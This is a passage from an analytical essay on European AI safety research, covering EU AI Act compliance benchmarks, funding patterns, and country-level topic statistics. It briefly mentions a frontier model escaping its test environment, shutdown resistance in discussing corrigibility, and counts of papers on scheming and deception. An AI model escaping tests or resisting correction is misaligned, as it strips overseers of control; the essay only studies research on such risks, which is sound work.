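Claude appears less transparent, but without the watermark item it would score 0.96 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.95. The two models' overall scores would then both be 0.89. Guldimann and colleagues warn readers not to use the results as a ranking, and the effect of this one item supports their warning.

#### What has no test

Some of the Act's requirements changed meaning when researchers turned them into a benchmark. The Act says that people who use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output. No method for looking inside large language models worked well enough at that scale, so the researchers instead measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets only 70 right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. This measure is useful, but a well-calibrated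 model can still produce output that nobody can interpret.

The meaning of "corrigibility" changed even more. In alignment research, it means that an AI system accepts correction and doesn't resist being shut down. The word "corrigible" also appears in Article 7 of the Act, among the criteria for adding a new use of AI to the high-risk list. There it describes outcomes, such as whether an office can easily reverse a wrong decision about somebody's benefits. Guldimann and colleagues treated corrigibility as a property of models, found no accepted definition or test, and called for more research. Their call is welcome, but it rests on a broad reading of Article 7, which a good appeals procedure could satisfy.

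Also, no standard sets a pass mark for the scores, so a result of 0.77 for resisting attacks doesn't show whether a model complies. The pass mark should depend on the use, since a weakness that is tolerable in a tool for writing birthday cards may be unacceptable in a hospital. Tests of a model on its own cannot take the use into account.

### Does regulation create safety science or paperwork?

Guldimann and colleagues expected the Act to have a large effect on research by making developers and academics work on neglected problems. Watermarking gives some support to this view. Jonas Geiping, now in Tübingen, had helped develop a method for marking text in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so the Act turned an existing, optional technique into a legal duty. Since August 2026 companies have had to put technical marks in the output of newly released systems that produce text, images, audio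 or video, and they had until 2 December to do the same for older systems. This gives them a reason to fund work on marks that survive paraphrasing, a problem they could previously ignore.

The AI Office has also become a substantial employer. Soares reports that it had 145 staff by July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team. That team has nearly three times as many people as the continent's dedicated technical organisations had in the 2025 workforce count, although AI Office staff may spend their time reading company reports rather than doing research. Graduates in Europe who want to work on the risks of frontier models can now consider a career at a regulator.

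There is also a good case that regulation draws effort away from research and into compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is an example of what the law produces. It examines one commitment in the Code, which requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. The report interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other dangerous industries and ends with a detailed checklist. Clear responsibilities may well help a company handle an emergency, but the checklist cannot reveal whether a model is deceiving its testers. Much of COMPL-AI likewise consists of choosing and combining existing tests.

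Whether compliance work displaces research depends on who does it. Lawyers were already writing legal analyses before the AI Act and would not otherwise be studying deceptive models. Experienced technical people are scarcer. Gergő Gáspár, who co-directed the European Network for AI Safety, wrote that both the AI Office and the safety community were short of senior talent. If the AI Office hires a senior researcher from a university, the university may lose several doctoral projects. Training can ease the shortage, and former participants in ML4Good's bootcamps now work at the AI Office, but a short bootcamp does not produce senior staff.

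The timing suggests that regulation has so far had little effect on the continent's best-known technical work. AgentDojo came out more than a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and Skill-Inject responded to a new product feature, not to a law. CeSIA's manipulation contract and COMPL-AI stem much more clearly from the law. COMPL-AI came partly from Switzerland, which is outside the EU, but Swiss researchers may still find the Act worth studying because it applies to any company that sells AI in the EU.

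Enforcement may eventually matter more to science than funding does, because the Commission can demand access to models that no university could train. So far, outsiders can learn little from it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, panel members must keep what they see confidential, and companies will want their answers about incidents kept confidential too. A professor on the panel could know why a frontier model escaped its test environment but be unable to tell doctoral students who are trying to prevent such escapes.

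## Comparisons between places: did location change the problems studied?

Any two places differ in more than location, so a comparison between them can hold only one or two other influences fixed. The funder is the easiest to hold fixed, because one donor paid for similar work on both sides of the Atlantic.

### One donor, eight universities

Around 2021 Open Philanthropy funded research on adversarial robustness at several American universities and in Tübingen, and described the grants in almost the same terms. Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford and Matthias Hein in Tübingen both received money for "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, also lists some of the American grants on pages such as *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Longterm Wiki, an online database of grants, lists another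 in *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*.

| Researcher | University | Amount | Date, where known | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Probably 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | Longterm Wiki |
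| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

These nine grants total about $4.4 million. Hein's grant and Wieland Brendel's, both from 2021, make up about a sixth of the total for all eleven. Catherine Olsson, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, investigated both Tübingen grants and at least seven of the American ones.

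Tübingen's work on robustness therefore needs no local explanation. The nearby car industry may have given researchers there some good examples, but it cannot explain why people at MIT and Berkeley chose the same problem. However, Open Philanthropy picked these researchers for their topic, so the grants are not evidence that the two regions had the same interests overall.

Researchers in Tübingen were already studying robustness when the grants came. They had released their package of attacks, Foolbox, in 2017. Brendel had co-written guidelines on testing defences in 2019, and Hein and Francesco Croce had published AutoAttack in 2020. Open Philanthropy was also interested early. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a December 2019 grant of $1,111,000 over three years to Jacob Steinhardt's group, partly for robustness. Both the donor and the researchers may have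 been following the field. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in their robustness clusters before 2014, slow growth from about 2015, and a sharp rise from about 2017.

The grants could still have kept people on the topic for longer. Xie's group at Santa Cruz later received another $114,000 from Open Philanthropy for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. Grants of this size can determine what one or two students work on, but they do not redirect a whole department. Other funding was also available. Cyber Valley's *Wieland Brendel* links to a November 2021 news item about five million euros from the Carl Zeiss Foundation for safe medical AI systems and their certification. Two groups with the same American donor can therefore differ greatly in their other funding.

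Steinhardt's grant also covered value learning (working out what people want) and ways to combine different people's preferences. Both Tübingen grants were for robustness alone, which hints at a regional difference. If this pattern held across dozens of grants, it would suggest that the donor funded alignment in California and reliability in Germany. But Song and Wagner, also at Berkeley, had grants for robustness alone, so the difference may have more to do with Steinhardt than with Berkeley.

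An open call for proposals would allow a better test. In one such call, Open Philanthropy invited anyone to propose work on aligning deep-learning systems, within research directions it had chosen, and offered up to $1 million over up to two years. If German and American applicants consistently preferred different directions, that would be evidence that their interests differ. The test would require a list of all the applicants, though, because the choice of winners again reflects the donor's preferences.

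### Do countries specialise?

Counts of papers by topic and country are not limited to work the donor chose to fund. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) looked for clusters of papers, linked by citations, in which at least a quarter of the papers had a word such as "robustness", "privacy" or "fairness" in the title or abstract. They found 18 clusters, six of them about adversarial attacks. According to ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2*, at least one European country was among the three most productive countries in 13 of the 18.

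That is a respectable result, but it includes the United Kingdom, and it is not clear how many of the 13 would remain without it. A place in the top three also reflects a country's size more than its preferences. A country that writes 6% of the papers on every topic might come third in all 18 clusters without preferring any of them. Preference needs a different measure, known as revealed comparative advantage:

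advantage = topic's share of the country's papers ÷ topic's share of the world's papers

In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) measured how much countries specialized in each of 150 topics, using 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. A value above 1 means that a country publishes more on a topic than its overall output would suggest. Germany stood out in language processing, France in mathematical topics, China in computer vision and Japan in robotics.

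Zhou and colleagues also studied how countries come to specialise in new research topics. They treated two topics as close if the same authors tended to publish on both. From one decade to the next, a country was more likely to start specialising in a topic if it already specialised in many topics close to it. By the same logic, researchers in a town with many computer vision specialists should find it easy to start work on attacks against image classifiers.

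This is good evidence that local tradition matters in AI research generally. But it cannot separate the effect of location from the effect of training, because a tradition consists of people and their skills. National profiles can also be a poor guide to individual towns. Germany's speciality was language, but the best-known robustness research in Tübingen began with images.

#### How strongly does topic depend on country?

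For research on AI bias, there is a direct answer. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, sorted 692 papers into five subjects: general methods, language models, health, recommender systems and methods for networks of linked data. They then took the 11 countries with at least ten papers each, going by the first author's country, and measured the link between country and subject with a statistic called Cramér's V:

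V = √( χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)) )

Here χ² measures how far the real counts are from what they would be if every country had the same mix of subjects, n is the number of papers, and k is the number of countries or the number of subjects, whichever is smaller (here 5). V is 0 if all countries have the same mix and 1 if each country writes on only one subject. For example, if two countries each write 100 papers across two subjects, and one splits them 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, V is 0.2.

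Shrestha and colleagues found a V of 0.231, which they call weak to moderate. Part of that is noise. Their figures imply a sample of about 580 papers, and even if country and subject were unrelated, χ² for 11 countries and five subjects would average about 40. That alone would give

√( 40 ÷ (580 × 4) ) ≈ 0.13

The actual χ² was 123.78, far too high to be due to chance, so location and topic are linked. But the link is weaker than 0.231 suggests, and China alone accounts for more than a third of the total χ², according to a rough reconstruction from the published shares. Chinese first authors wrote 17.2% of the papers on language models but only 1.3% of those on general methods. Germany is closer to the average, with about 23 of its 39 papers (59%) on general methods, compared with 46% of the whole collection.

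Bias research is only a rough guide to how location affects the rest of safety research. Discrimination depends on a country's laws, languages and minorities, whereas an attack on an image classifier works the same way in Tübingen and Boston, so location probably matters less in robustness research than in bias research. It could matter more in alignment, because research on frontier models may depend on access to a few companies, most of them in the United States.

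#### The nearest thing to a direct study

No recent study seems to have sorted safety papers by both topic and individual continental country. The closest is still the one from 2022 by Toner and Acharya, who sorted 15,197 papers into three topics and treated the EU as a single bloc:

| Topic | Papers | Position of the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Not close to the lead, with growth much like the "rest of the world" group |
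| Interpretability | 5,004 | Close second to the United States |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Second to the United States, with little recent growth |

Reward learning means teaching a system its goal through interaction with people, for example by letting a robot watch a person do a task. Much of this research aims to make robots more responsive rather than safer.

The EU ranked second in reward learning as well as in interpretability, which weakens the guess that data-protection law explains its interpretability ranking. A legal duty to explain decisions gives researchers no reason to study how robots learn from demonstrations. The law might still help explain why interpretability kept growing in the EU while reward learning did not.

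The EU stood out least in robustness research, although Tübingen was known for it. A few prominent groups can evidently give a misleading picture of a continent. These figures exclude Switzerland and stop at about 2020, before most research on language models.

The more recent *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out continental Europe when it compares the topics of language-model papers. The comparison covers only the three most productive countries, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Researchers in all three worked on reasoning and on models' false statements, and the countries differed mainly in applications, such as robots in the United States and medicine in the United Kingdom. Germany was among the ten most productive countries, but its topics were not compared.

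### Switzerland as a control for EU law

EU law binds Tübingen but not nearby Zurich. In principle this allows a simple calculation:

effect of EU law = change in Tübingen − change in Zurich

Anything that altered research everywhere, such as the arrival of chatbots, should affect both places and cancel out. A selection of well-known papers gives a first impression of what each side was doing in the same years:

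| Year | Led from Switzerland | Led from Tübingen | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | AutoAttack | RobustBench, with Lausanne |
| 2024 | AgentDojo, COMPL-AI | | GovSim, with Zurich and Toronto |
| 2026 | | Skill-Inject, PostTrainBench | Draft on AI and democracy |

The empty cells are gaps in the selection and do not mean that a group was idle. Even so, the topics do not divide along the border. AgentDojo and Skill-Inject address closely related problems, and their clearest difference is the two years of technical progress between them.

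COMPL-AI, the paper most obviously about EU law, came from Zurich and Sofia. If the AI Act mainly influenced researchers who live under it, we would expect such a paper to come from Tübingen before Zurich, which is outside the EU. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts papers on AI governance into nine types of system and finds that the United States produced the most papers, or tied for the most, in eight. On social scoring, which the Act bans, there were two papers, one from Germany and one from the United States. These counts show that researchers can study the Act's subjects without living under it. They are not evidence of a special American interest in European law, because the United States produces a lot of research on almost every AI topic.

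Zurich has serious weaknesses as a control. It shares papers, people and tools with Tübingen. If a group in Tübingen changed course because of the Act and its co-authors in Zurich followed, both places would change by the same amount and the calculation would give zero. The Act also affects Zurich directly, because Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must obey it.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi started their groups in Tübingen within the next two months. Any change in Tübingen's research after that summer could therefore be due to the law or to the plans the two new group leaders brought with them. Their published plans make the second explanation more likely.

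The Swiss comparison is therefore evidence against a large and simple effect, in which EU groups study the topics EU law mentions and Swiss groups do not. It could easily miss a small effect, or one that spread across the border through joint work.

### Are the continent's missing topics missing elsewhere?

Few continental groups work mainly on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, or on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Researchers in Stuttgart study deception, but few elsewhere on the continent do. This scarcity may not have a specifically European cause, because these topics may be uncommon everywhere.

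In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether safety research deals with racial harm and found that none of it named Black communities. For their worldwide count, they had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Under a narrow definition of safety, which covers the alignment and misuse of highly capable systems, 2,182 papers were about safety. Only 14 of those were mainly about scheming and deception.

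Suppose continental researchers write a tenth of the papers on every topic, which is a reasonable guess from ETO's country totals. The chance that they wrote none of the n papers on a topic is then 0.9ⁿ.

| Topic | Papers worldwide | Expected from the continent | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | 2 | 0.2 | 81% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 1.1 | 31% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 1.4 | 23% |
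| Safety of many interacting agents | 19 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 3.7 | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 11.3 | Under 0.01% |

Hardly anyone published on scheming at these conferences, so it would be unremarkable if the continent had published nothing on it in six years, but a complete absence of papers on scalable oversight would need an explanation. Silva and Oduro did not sort the papers by country, so their figures cannot show whether there is such an absence. The scarcity of the other topics is not unique to Europe. In the count of three machine-learning conferences, which runs into 2026, scheming also made up about 1% of safety papers.

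Both counts miss company reports, forum posts and most preprints. These omissions matter for topics such as AI control, which researchers often discuss outside conferences. With only 14 papers on a topic, a few classification errors could also change the result. When Silva and Oduro's model and a second model classified a paper differently, a human check supported Silva and Oduro's model in 73% of cases.

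Rare topics can also make a country look specialised when it isn't. Imagine a country that produces 1% of the world's safety papers, including one of the 19 on interacting agents. Its comparative advantage in that topic would be

(1 ÷ 19) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 5.3

Without that one paper, the figure would be zero. A single productive group in Prague could therefore make interest in interacting agents appear five times as high in the Czech Republic as in the rest of the world, even though that interest, while real, would be limited to a few people.

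#### A European pattern or an academic one?

Some of the gaps may exist because most continental safety researchers work at universities and public institutes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities.

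A European university that publishes more on fairness than on alignment may therefore do so because it is a university rather than because it is in Europe. The comparison includes no European universities, so it cannot show whether Tübingen or Zurich fits the American academic pattern. The two universities' work on agents suggests that, at least in testing, they may be closer to the companies than many American departments are.

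Strauss and colleagues also found that only 6% of the universities' papers on generative AI, and 4% of the companies', dealt with areas where deployed systems may do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. If Europe's tradition of trustworthy AI influences which problems researchers there choose, it ought to make them more interested in such harms.

Silva and Oduro's data could help test whether the EU's emphasis on human oversight and fairness has changed what safety researchers do. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, and only about 1% included studies of people. If the EU's emphasis had an effect, papers from the continent should include noticeably more studies of people than papers from elsewhere. The test would require adding the authors' institutions to the data and comparing universities only with other universities.
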